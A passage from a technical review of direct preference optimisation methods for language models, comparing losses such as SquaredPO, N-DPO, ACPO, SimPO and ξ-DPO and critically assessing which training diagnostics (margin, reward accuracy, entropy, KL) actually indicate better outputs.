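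They then find which other penalties avoid this forced reduction. A penalty must pass their test to prevent displacement, but they do not prove that passing is sufficient. The penalty they try gives SquaredPO, which replaces each log-ratio log t in the DPO loss with (log t)/t, where t is the trained model's probability of a response divided by the reference model's.

| t | 1 | 1/2 | 1/10 | 1/100 |
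|---|---|---|---|---|
| log t, used by DPO | 0 | −0.69 | −2.3 | −4.6 |
| (log t)/t, used by SquaredPO | 0 | −1.39 | −23 | −461 |

Under SquaredPO, a large fall in the preferred response's probability produces an extremely large loss. But the change from DPO also affects the dispreferred response. Suppose the preferred response's probability stays the same and the dispreferred response's falls to a hundredth of its reference value. With β = 0.01, the value used in the experiments, the DPO loss barely changes, to 0.67, while the SquaredPO loss falls to 0.01, so SquaredPO has almost finished training on that pair.

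Pipano and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on Reddit summaries for up to four epochs, with settings chosen for DPO. GPT-4 compared the model's summaries after this training with those from before it, so a score of 50 per cent would mean no improvement.

| Win rate (%) | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 4 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 51.8 | 45.0 | 34.7 |
| SquaredPO | 50.8 | 50.6 | 51.0 |

The likelihood of preferred responses still fell under SquaredPO, but much less than under DPO. Of the preferred responses that became less likely in DPO's first epoch, 99.6 per cent became even less likely in each of the next three. Under SquaredPO, the figure was 4.2 per cent.

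SquaredPO prevented severe displacement and scored 16 points higher than DPO after four epochs, but almost all of that advantage came from avoiding damage. It never did clearly better than the untrained model, and after one epoch it scored no higher than DPO on AlpacaEval 2 (29.2 per cent against 29.6, corrected for length) or MT-Bench. A model that had hardly changed would give about the same results. Showing that the preferred likelihood itself mattered would require comparing SquaredPO with a DPO model kept equally close to the reference by a larger β.

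### Normalised rewards

The retention term has a worse record in open-ended chat, as Shi and colleagues' sweep over its weight suggested. Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, propose preserving the pair's combined probability instead. Their penalty is

λ · ( log[ (p_w + p_l) / (p_w,ref + p_l,ref) ] )²,

where p is again the average probability per token. If the two values start at 0.30 and 0.28, the penalty is zero when they become 0.40 and 0.18, but positive when both fall. The idea is that less probability should then escape to unseen responses. This is only approximate, because per-token averages do not add up to one over all responses, so a constant sum does not fix the probability of writing one of the two.

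N-DPO adds this penalty to length-normalised DPO. Im and colleagues trained three models on UltraFeedback and compared N-DPO with DPO, DPO with a retention term, and DPO-Positive. Each cell gives the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, then the average percentage-point change across seven tests of knowledge and reasoning.

| Training | Mistral 7B Instruct | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | OLMo 7B SFT |
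|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2 / – | 18.8 / – | 4.5 / – |
| DPO | 23.7 / −2.8 | 21.7 / −3.3 | 9.0 / −1.6 |
| N-DPO | 25.5 / −1.0 | 25.0 / +3.0 | 9.9 / +0.7 |
| DPO with retention term | 20.1 / +3.9 | 4.1 / +0.5 | 2.7 / −4.9 |
| DPO-Positive | 18.2 / +0.8 | 15.9 / +1.4 | 4.4 / +1.3 |

N-DPO improved on DPO in both respects for all three models, raising win rate by 0.9 to 3.3 points. (The abstract reports a gain of more than 20 per cent for Llama, but the gain calculated from these figures is 15 per cent.) The retention term and DPO-Positive both scored below plain DPO in chat every time. DPO-Positive barely changed the chat performance of two of the models, though it slightly improved all three on the other tests.

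The retention result for Llama looks like a failed run. The model preferred the better response in only 38 per cent of UltraFeedback pairs, which is worse than guessing, and the paper's appendix gives a much higher score for the same method on an older version of AlpacaEval. The other two models still scored 3.6 and 6.3 points below DPO. A likely reason for the contrast with GSM8K is the source of the preferred responses. In Pang's experiments they were correct solutions, mostly generated by the model itself, whereas in UltraFeedback they come from a mixture of chatbots. Making a model more likely to write like those chatbots helps only if they write better than it does.

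N-DPO's success is less clearly due to likelihood than its design suggests. For Llama, the preferred likelihood stayed more stable than under DPO. For the other two models, Im and colleagues report the average change in log-probability over a sample of response tokens:

| Model | DPO | N-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | −0.30 | −0.48 |
| OLMo 7B SFT | −0.16 | −0.38 |

On average, the likelihood of the tokens fell more under N-DPO than under DPO, yet the models trained with N-DPO wrote better answers. These averages combine preferred and dispreferred responses, so they don't show how the likelihood of the preferred ones changed. N-DPO also used learning rates about three times as high, which could explain both the larger falls and some of the improvement. A separate comparison gives better estimates of the penalty's own effect. Adding the penalty to length-normalised DPO raised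 the win rate by 1.9 points for Mistral, 0.9 for Llama and 0.7 for OLMo.

The same data help to explain how answers can improve while likelihood falls. About 5 per cent of the Mistral tokens account for two-thirds of the net fall in likelihood under DPO. Many of these tokens are full stops, line breaks and words such as "the", where choosing a different token often does no harm. Only 2.4 per cent of them are numbers. In a mathematical solution, an equally large fall on a number could change the answer.

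### ACPO in models that process images

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ACPO*, make a similar argument about models that answer questions about images. They argue that when DPO makes the correct words shared by good and bad descriptions of a picture less likely, the model relies on what usually appears in text and describes objects that are not in the picture.

ACPO reduces the push on the dispreferred response once the pair is far enough apart:

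The loss is L = −log σ( r_w − a · r_l ), where a = ( r_w − 0.1 · (|y_w| + |y_l|) ) / r_l and a is kept between 0.3 and 0.95.

Training treats a as a constant at each step. For a pair with 100 tokens in total, the target margin is 10. If the rewards are 2 and −16, the margin is 18 and a is 0.5, so the dispreferred response gets half as much weight in the update as the preferred one.

Huang and colleagues trained the 14-billion-parameter InternVL3 on about 320,000 private preference pairs. POPE tests whether a model can tell if particular objects are in an image, and MM-IFEval tests how well it follows instructions.

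| | Untrained | DPO | ACPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final preferred reward | 0 | about +2 | about +10 |
| Final margin | 0 | about 27 | about 30 |
| POPE | 88.48 | 86.89 | 89.22 |
| MM-IFEval | 0.480 | 0.500 | 0.570 |

Preferred likelihood rose together with output quality, which was 2.3 points higher than DPO's on POPE and 0.07 higher on MM-IFEval. The 8B model also improved, by 2.5 points on POPE. DPO's preferred reward was also positive, meaning that the preferred responses were more likely than before training, though it had fallen from an earlier peak. But as in Yuan's experiment, a positive preferred reward did not prevent damage, and DPO made the model worse on POPE.

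The other methods in the comparison make likelihood look less important. IPO barely changed the preferred reward and so ended with a lower one than DPO, yet it scored 88.71 on POPE. DPO-Shift raised the reward about half as much as ACPO and scored 89.00, almost the same as ACPO. ACPO's margin was also slightly wider, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the preferred likelihood from the effects of the margin or a weaker push on the dispreferred response.

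Gemini also preferred ACPO's answers to DPO's in direct comparisons. However, Huang and colleagues gave Gemini the preferred responses as the standard for judging. ACPO makes such responses more likely, so this test partly rewards the model for doing what the loss trained it to do.

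## Experiments that set the margin through the loss or the data

In most of the experiments so far, researchers measured the margin as it grew. They can also try to set it by writing a minimum margin into the loss or by choosing training pairs whose responses are further apart. If a wide margin is itself good for a model, deliberately widening it should improve the model's writing.

### SimPO's target margin

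Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, introduced the best-known loss with a required lead. They had noticed that DPO's implicit reward often disagrees with the model's own probabilities. On the UltraFeedback training pairs, their DPO model gave the preferred response the higher implicit reward about 73 per cent of the time, but the higher per-token likelihood only 51 per cent of the time. SimPO compares the likelihoods directly:

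L = −log σ( β · log π(y_w|x) / |y_w| − β · log π(y_l|x) / |y_l| − γ ).

Each response's score is β times its average log-probability per token. The lead is the preferred response's score minus the other's, and γ is its target. With β = 2 and γ = 1, a pair meets the target when the preferred response's average log-probability per token is at least 0.5 higher than the other's.

"Target" is a slightly misleading word here, because the SimPO loss, unlike IPO's, keeps falling once the lead has passed it. In practice, γ sets how hard training keeps pushing on pairs that the model already orders correctly. The push is proportional to σ(γ − lead):

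| Target γ | Push at a lead of 0 | At a lead of 2 | At a lead of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1.6 | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| 2.4 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.17 |

Meng and colleagues varied SimPO's target margin, γ, from 0 to 2.4. Raising it increased reward accuracy on held-out pairs, but only by a few percentage points, while the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose at first and then fell. Higher targets also widened the spread of margins and lowered the average likelihood of the preferred responses. Because SimPO has no reference model, its reward accuracy equals ranking accuracy computed with per-token average log-likelihoods. The sweep therefore matches what Chen's group saw during training, where ranking kept improving after the model's writing had begun to get worse.

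A separate test compared the tuned target with no target. Each cell gives the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rate, then the Arena-Hard win rate, both as percentages.

| Training | Mistral 7B Base | Mistral 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1 / 10.4 | 26.8 / 16.3 |
| SimPO with γ = 0 | 16.8 / 11.7 | 30.9 / 20.5 |
| SimPO with tuned γ | 21.5 / 16.6 | 32.1 / 21.0 |
| SimPO with summed log-likelihoods | 11.9 / 9.4 | 19.1 / 16.3 |

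The target margin added 4.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 for the Base model but only 1.2 for the Instruct model. The smaller gain could be noise, since the benchmark has 805 prompts. Averaging over tokens had a larger effect for both models.

Only γ changed in these tests, which makes them cleaner than most of the evidence on margins. But the preferred-response likelihood fell as the target margin rose, so the sweep can't show whether the later decline in win rate came from the larger margins or the lower likelihoods.

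### A bounded margin

SimPO's γ is awkward to choose because its effect depends on β. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ξ-DPO*, replaced the lead with a ratio in which β cancels. Writing a_w and a_l for the two responses' average log-probabilities per token, the ratio margin and the loss are

ratio = (a_w − a_l) / |a_w + a_l|,

L = f(ξ − ratio)².

The ratio always lies between −1 and 1, and ξ is its target. For example, averages of −1.0 and −1.5 give a ratio of 0.2. The function f leaves positive numbers unchanged and shrinks negative ones almost to zero, so a pair whose ratio exceeds ξ contributes almost nothing.

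The bound does not limit how far the likelihoods can move. Averages of −10 and −15 also give a ratio of 0.2, although both responses are far less likely and the gap between them is ten times as wide. Fan and colleagues define each reward as the average log-probability divided by |a_w + a_l|, so the two rewards always add up to −1, and one has to rise whenever the other falls. They take training curves in which the preferred reward rises and the dispreferred one falls as a sign of healthy training, but if the curves show these rewards, both responses could have been becoming less likely.

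The table gives length-corrected win rates (%) on AlpacaEval 2. All four starting models were already chat models. The two Llama columns use the same starting model, but a stronger reward model chose the preferred responses for the second.

| Training | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B, stronger labels | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0 | 24.0 | 19.0 | 48.7 |
| DPO | 40.2 | 51.9 | 20.3 | 70.4 |
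| SimPO | 43.8 | 55.6 | 30.2 | 72.4 |
| α-DPO | 46.6 | 58.7 | 32.3 | 73.4 |
| ξ-DPO | 47.1 | 57.5 | 33.2 | 75.4 |
| Target ξ | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.28 |

ξ-DPO beat SimPO by 1.9 to 3.3 points. On Spider, a test in which the model writes database queries and a program checks the results, the advantage nearly disappeared (69.0 per cent against 68.7).

These comparisons change much more than the margin. ξ-DPO also replaces the log-sigmoid with a squared loss, weights the pairs differently and mostly ignores those past the target. The baselines are uncertain too. For DPO on Mistral 7B Instruct, Fan's table gives 20.3 per cent and Meng's gives 26.8, and this difference is bigger than any between ξ-DPO and SimPO.

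Runs that changed only ξ are more informative. Fan and colleagues set this target at either the 95th or the 99.9th percentile of the ratios under the starting model. For Mistral, the higher target raised the win rate from 29.3 to 33.2 per cent. But for Llama with the stronger labels, it lowered the win rate from 57.5 to 19.2 per cent, below that of the untrained model, and the answers became repetitive.

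The paper's figures suggest that developers can't choose a suitable target from the starting distribution, although the paper argues that they can. The two Llama datasets have almost the same distribution, with 95th percentiles of 0.33 and 0.35 and 99th percentiles of 0.60 and 0.64. Yet a target of 0.90 worked well on one, while a target somewhere between 0.64 and 0.92 ruined the model on the other. Fan and colleagues choose the percentile based on the strength of the reward model that labelled the data, which can't be determined from the starting model's likelihoods.

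The loss's effect on pairs that have passed the target can matter as much as the target itself. When Fan and colleagues removed f, training pulled these pairs back towards the target by making the preferred response less likely and the dispreferred one more likely. With ξ unchanged, the win rate of the Llama model with stronger labels fell from 57.5 to 21.7 per cent.

They also tested SimPO's own target on Pythia 2.8B, using pairs with small and large gaps:

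| Pairs | β | Win rate at γ = 1 | At γ = 3 | At γ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small gap | 2 | 49.5 | 46.9 | 3.2 |
| Large gap | 10 | 30.2 | 30.7 | 31.5 |

Fan and colleagues conclude that γ matters much more for small-gap data, but the difference in β alone could explain this result. The lead that γ requires in log-likelihood per token is γ/β, which ranges from 0.5 to 3 in the small-gap runs (first row) but only from 0.1 to 0.6 in the large-gap runs (second row). None of the large-gap runs therefore required a large lead.

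### Why a good target does not make the margin a score

A target margin is a setting, like the learning rate, which developers choose by training several models and judging their outputs. Neither setting measures the quality of a finished model. The margin a model reaches is a result of training, but it depends on the target, β, the data and the number of updates as well as on anything the model has learned about good writing.

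Meeting the target margin shows that the optimiser optimised the loss, but not that doing so improved the model. Both sets of experiments used win rates to determine that. A developer who sees a wide margin in a SimPO run can't tell from it whether a higher target would help or whether the target is already past its best value. The best target for one dataset doesn't predict the best target for another, as the two Llama runs showed.

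### Eight losses under the same conditions

In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (ICML 2026), Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues tested how much of the reported advantage of newer losses remains in a fair comparison. Within each experiment, every method started from the same fine-tuned model and trained on the same pairs. They tuned β separately for each method, trying at least six values of β and up to four learning rates.

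Gorbatovski and colleagues also moved the supervised parts of ORPO and ASFT, a similar method, into a separate first stage and added a β to both methods.

Four of the eight losses depend only on the difference between the two responses' scores. The other four set a separate goal for each response, a high score for the preferred one and a low score for the dispreferred one. The table shows win rates (%) for a 3B Llama model on Reddit summaries and an 8B Llama model on Arena-Hard.

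| Loss | What it scores | Summaries, 3B | Arena-Hard, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | the difference | 91.2 | 19.0 |
| IPO | the difference | 91.4 | 19.1 |
| SimPO | the difference | 91.6 | 21.5 |
| ORPO | the difference | 90.2 | 20.9 |
| APO-Zero | each response | 92.6 | 17.3 |
| NCA | each response | 91.8 | 15.1 |
| Cal-DPO | each response | 91.4 | 15.2 |
| ASFT | each response | 87.2 | 13.5 |

On Arena-Hard, all four losses that score the difference between responses did better than all four that score each response separately. Mistral 7B showed the same division, but the 3B model did not show it consistently on either task. Gorbatovski and colleagues suspect that scoring each response separately wastes some of the model's capacity on raising or lowering all the scores for a prompt together. This waste would not matter on very easy tasks, and on very hard ones the model would have no capacity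 to spare for it.

Differences within the first group were much less certain. SimPO scored 2.5 points above DPO, but each score has an interval of about ±1.9 points. IPO, which also has a target, scored the same as DPO, whereas in Meng's comparison it scored 3 to 7 points below DPO on AlpacaEval 2.

Tuning may explain part of this. DPO did best at β = 0.003 for the 8B Llama model and at 0.005 for Mistral, but Fan and colleagues list only 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 as the values they searched for DPO. IPO did best on chat data with β = 0.001, which sets its target for the difference between the log-ratios at 500. A target that large may mainly keep pushing the difference up rather than stop it at a set value.

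The losses differ in form, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the target margin. For the 8B model, Gorbatovski and colleagues always kept SimPO's γ at half of β. For Mistral they tried seven values, and the best was apparently the largest, 1.0, so that sweep does not show where larger values stop helping.

The results bear on the preferred likelihood because losses with separate goals, unlike those that score the difference, directly reward a rise in it. Lin and Han's binary loss, which has separate goals, beat DPO on mathematics. But when Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 models on mathematics, the losses that score the difference did as well as or better than those with separate goals. The data may explain why the results differ, because Lin and Han's preferred solutions were minimal corrections of the dispreferred ones. In chat, putting the supervised term back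 into ORPO lowered the 8B model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 24.1 to 13.4 per cent, which is consistent with the poor record of retention terms on UltraFeedback.

### A quality gap is not a margin

Developers can also try to widen the margin through the data, by pairing good responses with much worse ones. This widens the quality gap, which is a property of the two texts. If a reward model scores one answer at −3.0 and another at −6.5, the gap is 3.5 whichever model trains on the pair. The DPO margin starts at zero and could end at 1 or at 10, depending on the training. The ordinary DPO loss uses only the label for which answer is better, not the size of the gap. A wide gap may make two responses easier to separate, but it doesn't determine the margin.

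*What Matters in Data for DPO?* varied the quality of the preferred responses separately from the gap. It trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, fine-tuned by the Allen Institute for AI, on six versions of UltraFeedback. A 27-billion-parameter reward model scored every response, and each result is an average of three runs. The last column gives the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which was 12.7 per cent before preference training.

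| Average score of preferred responses | Average quality gap | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0 |
| −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6 |
| −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2 |
| −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4 |
| −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3 |
| −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3 |

Win rate follows the first column exactly. The dataset with the widest gap ranked third in win rate, behind one with less than half the gap but better preferred responses. Between datasets with the same preferred responses, a wider gap added only 1.4 and 0.8 points, which could be chance. At a similar gap, better preferred responses added 8.7 and 7.1 points.

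The first two rows, and the next two, come closest to a controlled test because only the dispreferred responses differ within each pair. The comparisons at a similar gap are less controlled, since improving the preferred responses without widening the gap means improving the dispreferred ones too. Another experiment in the paper suggests that the change in dispreferred responses matters little. When the best available response was always preferred, replacing the worst dispreferred responses with much better ones lowered the win rate from 36.5 to 33.6 per cent on UltraFeedback and from 20.9 to 19.6 per cent on Open Assistant 2, another public dataset.

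The paper offers a reason. If the two responses in a pair come independently from distributions π_w and π_l, the lowest DPO loss belongs to the model

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · ( π_w(y|x) / π_l(y|x) )^(1/β).

When β is 1 and the dispreferred responses come from the reference model, π_l and π_ref cancel, so the best model imitates the preferred responses and can be no better than they are. Real training uses a much smaller β, so this is only a guide, but a further test supports it. Supervised fine-tuning on the best responses alone, with no dispreferred responses and therefore no margin in the loss, reached 35.8 per cent on UltraFeedback. DPO with the same preferred responses and dispreferred ones newly sampled from the current model reached 37.6 per cent.

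### Choosing pairs with a small implicit reward gap

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, selected data by a margin instead of a quality gap. They used a Llama 3 8B model already trained with DPO, along with its fine-tuned starting point, to compute the implicit reward gap for every pair in a dataset. They then trained the fine-tuned Llama 3.1 from the previous experiment on the 10 per cent of pairs with the smallest gaps. The datasets were Stanford Human Preferences, Skywork, UltraFeedback and RLHFlow, with between 61,000 and 385,000 pairs each. The table gives length-corrected win rates (%) on AlpacaEval 2.

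| Training pairs | Stanford | Skywork | UltraFeedback | RLHFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 17.8 | 18.1 | 18.4 | 18.7 |
| Random 10 per cent | 16.6 | 19.6 | 17.5 | 18.6 |
| Smallest-gap 10 per cent | 17.9 | 20.6 | 18.4 | 19.9 |

The selected pairs beat a random tenth of the data by about 1 point on each dataset. One difference of that size would be weak evidence, but all four are in the same direction. The random tenth also beat the full set on Skywork, so part of the selected pairs' apparent gain over full training there may come from training less.

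Qi and colleagues justify the method by arguing that, among pairs the model orders correctly, those with a gap near zero give the strongest training signal. But they rank pairs by the signed gap, so the most negative gaps come first. If the selecting model gives the preferred response the lower reward in more than 10 per cent of pairs, which is common on such data, it misorders every selected pair. The method may therefore work by finding pairs the selecting model misorders rather than pairs with gaps near zero.

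This finding is compatible with the small benefit of wide quality gaps, because a pair can contain one excellent and one poor answer and still have a negative implicit reward gap under a particular model. Qi and colleagues used another model's margins to choose which texts the trained model saw, but did not vary the margin it reached. The pairs that improved a model's writing did not generally improve ranking. When separate reward models were trained on the same selections, their overall ranking accuracy on RewardBench was slightly lower than with all the data for three of the four datasets.

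### Learning from questions the model already answers correctly

Preference pairs in mathematics usually consist of a correct solution, which is preferred, and an incorrect one. Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026), in *Learning from Saturated Data*, used pairs in which both solutions were correct. They found 2,302 GSM8K training questions on which every solution they sampled from Qwen3-1.7B-Base was correct, ranked the solutions to each question, and ran DPO with the top one preferred and the bottom one dispreferred.

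They ranked the solutions in four ways. In the first, a stronger model, Qwen3-30B, compared the solutions in pairs. In the second, the small model compared its own solutions in pairs. The third ranked solutions higher when the small model had been less uncertain about each next token while writing them, and the fourth was random. The table shows accuracy on the GSM8K test set with one attempt per question, and the share of questions answered correctly at least once in eight attempts.

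| Training | One attempt (%) | Eight attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 93.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 68.1 | 93.7 |
| DPO, stronger judge | 75.5 | 94.9 |
| DPO, least uncertainty | 71.2 | 94.0 |
| DPO, own judgement | 69.3 | 93.7 |
| DPO, random ranking | 67.7 | 93.6 |

Accuracy improved by 7.7 points with the stronger judge, although both solutions in every training pair were correct. Results with eight attempts barely changed, which suggests that the model mainly became more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve. The uncertainty ranking agreed moderately with the stronger judge's ranking (rank correlation 0.56), while the small model's own ranking had a slight negative correlation with it (−0.2).

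These runs did not set the margin either. They used the same questions and the same loss, but the choice of preferred solution changed the text that the model learned from. The DPO loss does not measure whether that choice was sensible. A margin of 3 gives a loss of 0.049 whether Qwen3-30B or a random number generator picked the preferred solution, but only training on Qwen3-30B's choices made the model better at mathematics.

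## What each training diagnostic can and cannot show

A DPO log can quickly reveal that training has gone wrong, but it does not show whether the model's answers are improving. An earlier version of Hugging Face's guide to its DPO trainer wrongly told users that a rising margin "indicates that the model is improving and generating better responses over time", even though the sample answer below that advice repeats one sentence about Hugging Face three times.

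The current guide no longer gives this advice, but the idea still appears elsewhere. *Thomson* (2026), a report on training a large model, says that rising accuracy and margin demonstrate "effective preference learning". This is true in the sense that the model learned to separate preferred responses from rejected ones. To find out whether its answers had improved, the developers scored new answers to prompts they had kept out of training.

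### What TRL logs by default

Hugging Face's TRL library now records the loss, the log-probabilities and implicit rewards of both responses, the margin, and the reward accuracy. It also records the entropy of the model's next-token predictions and how often the model's top prediction matches the next token in the preferred response. By default, it does not record KL divergence or any measure of text the model generates.

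| Quantity | What it shows | What it leaves open | A fault it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | How well the margins fit the labels | Whether the answers are better | No learning, if it stays at 0.693 |
| Preferred likelihood | How probable these exact responses are | Which other responses gained or lost probability | Collapse, if it falls by several units per token |
| Preferred reward | Whether these responses have become more likely since the start | Whether a fall is harmful | Likelihood displacement |
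| Dispreferred reward | How far training has suppressed these responses | What the model writes instead | A rise, which matters if the responses are unsafe |
| Margin | How far training has separated the pairs | Whether a wider margin is better | A wrong reference model, if it does not start at zero |
| Reward accuracy | How often the separation has the right sign | How well the model writes | Swapped labels, if it is well below 50 per cent on hand-checked pairs |
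| KL divergence | How far the model has moved | Whether it moved in a good direction | No learning, if near zero; runaway drift, if it shoots up |

The starting values are the most useful check. When DPO starts from the reference model, every pair has a margin of zero (*Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, 2026), so the loss starts at 0.693 whatever the data and β. A clearly different first value suggests the software has loaded the wrong reference model. If the loss is still 0.693 after a few hundred updates, the learning rate may be too low, the trainable weights may be frozen, or the labels may be close to random.

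Swapped labels are harder to spot. If a script has reversed every label, the model learns to prefer the worse responses, but the loss, margin and reward accuracy all look healthy, even on held-out pairs from the same file, because those pairs have the same error. A hundred hand-checked pairs would expose it, because an accuracy of 30 per cent on them would be four standard errors below chance. An accuracy near zero at the first update is harmless, however, because both rewards are zero then and TRL counts a pair as correct only if the preferred reward is higher.

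The loss also becomes less informative as training goes on. *LSC-DPO* (Qu, Han and colleagues, 2026) studies how the loss becomes less sensitive to the margin as the margin grows. If every pair's margin went from 5 to 7, the loss would fall by only 0.006, so the model can still be changing when the loss curve is flat.

To estimate KL divergence in the usual direction, KL(π ‖ π_ref), a developer samples answers from the current model and averages their log-likelihood under that model minus their log-likelihood under the reference model. Estimating KL(π_ref ‖ π) takes less compute because the developer can reuse one fixed set of answers from the reference model at every checkpoint and measure the average fall in their log-likelihood. But this second estimate can badly understate a collapse. If the model behaves as before half the time and otherwise writes a single string to which the reference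 model gives a log-probability of −200, KL(π ‖ π_ref) is about 99, while KL(π_ref ‖ π) is only 0.69.

### Entropy and total probability of the ten likeliest tokens

Shi and colleagues propose two warning signs that a model has trained too far. Both use the ten tokens that the model considers most likely at each position. The first sign is a fall in their entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where the sum runs over the ten tokens. It is low when one token dominates and high when all ten are about equally likely. The second sign is a fall in the ten tokens' total probability, which means that the model is more likely to pick something outside the ten.

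In this invented example, the entropy uses the ten probabilities after rescaling them to add up to one.

| Stage | Likeliest token | Each of the other nine | Total probability | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| Moderate training | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 2.14 |
| Too far, concentrated | 0.95 | 0.004 | 0.986 | 0.34 |
| Too far, spread out | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.74 | 3.16 |

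(Shi and colleagues give the maximum entropy as 1, but for ten tokens their formula gives 3.32, so their plots may use a different scale.)

In their DPO and IPO runs, entropy first rose and then fell, as in the first three rows. They attribute the rise to the wording of the preferred responses losing its initial dominance, so that other tokens could compete, and the fall to those tokens taking over. Entropy and win probability often changed direction at the same time. In some of the 35B model's DPO and IPO runs, both fell after about 500 updates. In the 7B runs on the private dataset, entropy later began to rise again and win probability improved with it, which is better evidence of a link than a single shared peak.

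In the hinge-loss runs, by contrast, entropy kept rising while the answers got worse, so the first sign was absent. The total probability of the ten tokens fell instead, as in the last row. Shi and colleagues suggest that such a model may start to mix languages within an answer.

The second sign has much less support than the first. The paper's appendix has three further sets of likelihood and entropy curves, two of which include hinge-loss runs, and total probability did not fall in any of them. A developer also can't know in advance which sign to expect. Rising entropy is healthy early in a DPO run, but it accompanied the decline under the hinge loss.

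Shi and colleagues suggest stopping when entropy falls below a threshold, but they don't give a threshold or report a run stopped this way. A fixed threshold looks hard to choose. In the example, entropy starts low, so a threshold of 1 would stop training before it began. The signal is the reversal in entropy, which a developer can recognise only after it has happened and only if the curve is smooth enough.

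Shi and colleagues identified and checked both signs in one study, using the same judge, and no independent test of either seems to have appeared by December 2026. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) mentions the signs without testing them. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports that in Pythia-410M, a small model, probability concentrated on outputs the model was already confident about while both responses in a pair became less likely. This fits the first sign but doesn't show when quality starts to fall. The entropy that TRL logs is not a direct substitute for the measure Shi and colleagues used, because it covers the whole vocabulary and is computed on the training responses rather than the model's outputs.

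### Other proposed stopping signals

The traditional signal is the loss on held-out pairs. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, trained several models on UltraFeedback and compared their answers with the starting model's after each epoch. Under DPO, win rate rose for the first few epochs and then dropped significantly. The checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss was not the best, and higher losses tended to go with better win rates. This is probably because a few confident mistakes can dominate the loss. One pair with a margin of −10 adds about as much loss as 14 pairs with a margin of zero, even if the model never generates anything like either response.

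Tang's signal, a positive preferred reward, takes no extra computation, but the evidence for it comes from 16 runs of one model. It would have given no clear warning in Yuan's runs, where the preferred reward stayed close to zero while the model lost much of its routing ability. The CHES score can flag risky pairs before training, but it doesn't indicate when to stop training.

In *ECHO*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) looked for warning signs inside the model. They trained Llama-2-7B to rank sets of four responses about driving, scoring each response by its per-token log-likelihood without a reference model. On 600 unseen sets, the trained model ranked the best response first 99.5 per cent of the time. But when it wrote its own answers, almost all degenerated into repeating the meaningless token "textt".

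They traced the failure to the model's final hidden embeddings. At each position in a set of responses, they subtracted the base model's vector from the trained model's, then averaged the differences. In the collapsing runs, training had added nearly the same vector at every position in both preferred and dispreferred responses. It therefore lowered both per-token scores by 15 to 65 units but changed the gap between them by at most 2.7 in an average set. Adding this vector to an untrained base model reproduced the collapse, while adding random vectors of the same length did not.

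The warning sign is a large increase in any single token's score. The size of the shift alone is not a warning, since supervised fine-tuning also produced a shift. The tokens that replaced the base model's highest-scoring tokens had typically started 17 to 39 units below them, whereas the shift from supervised fine-tuning raised no token's score by more than 3.4 units. A developer can calculate these increases from two checkpoints and some existing responses without generating any text.

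There is good evidence that the shift causes the collapse, but the warning may matter little for standard DPO, which did not collapse even with three times the usual training. Under the per-token ranking loss, 14 of 17 base models collapsed, some only after several times the usual training. The result is more relevant to SimPO, which also scores responses per token and collapsed in some of the longer runs.

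Some collapses are hard to detect without reading the output. In Gemma-2-9B, 11 of the 12 saved samples cycled through forms of the word "crash", but a standard check for repeated phrases flagged none of the model's samples, and the preferred responses became slightly more likely during training.

Li and colleagues also compared 17 runs on UltraFeedback. The better a run ranked held-out responses, the less often two public reward models scored its answers above the base model's. Distance from the base model may explain both results, if runs that moved further ranked better but wrote worse. Even so, choosing among these runs by ranking accuracy would tend to lead to a bad choice.

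### Testing answers from several checkpoints

None of these signals is reliable enough to replace testing the model's outputs. Monitoring win rate during training is expensive but possible, because developers can save checkpoints and test them afterwards, though Barla and colleagues call it impossible. The table gives the cost for a modest design with five checkpoints and 500 prompts.

| Step | Added cost |
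|---|---|
| Generate answers to held-out prompts | 2,500 answers per training run |
| Judge which answers are preferred | 2,500 comparisons per run |
| Test specific capabilities | A few hundred short answers per checkpoint, often with automatic scoring |
| Repeat with three seeds | Three times the training and all of the above |
| Split the margin into its two parts | None: TRL logs both |

**Choosing checkpoints.** The best checkpoint varies too much between runs to choose in advance. Many of Rafailov's Pythia runs peaked in the first quarter of an epoch. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) tested a checkpoint every 2,000 updates and found that a model trained on all the human-labelled pairs peaked after about 64 per cent of the data. The comparison should therefore include early checkpoints and the starting model, because training may have made the model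 worse.

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a Pythia 1B model trained with DPO on Reddit summaries reached a win rate of 52.3 per cent, then finished at 49.2 per cent. Some of that drop may be luck, because the highest of several noisy scores is usually too high. If five equally good checkpoints were each scored on 500 prompts with independent errors, the highest score would overstate the true win rate by about 2.6 points on average. Using the same prompts for every checkpoint reduces this bias, and retesting the top-scoring checkpoint on new prompts removes it.

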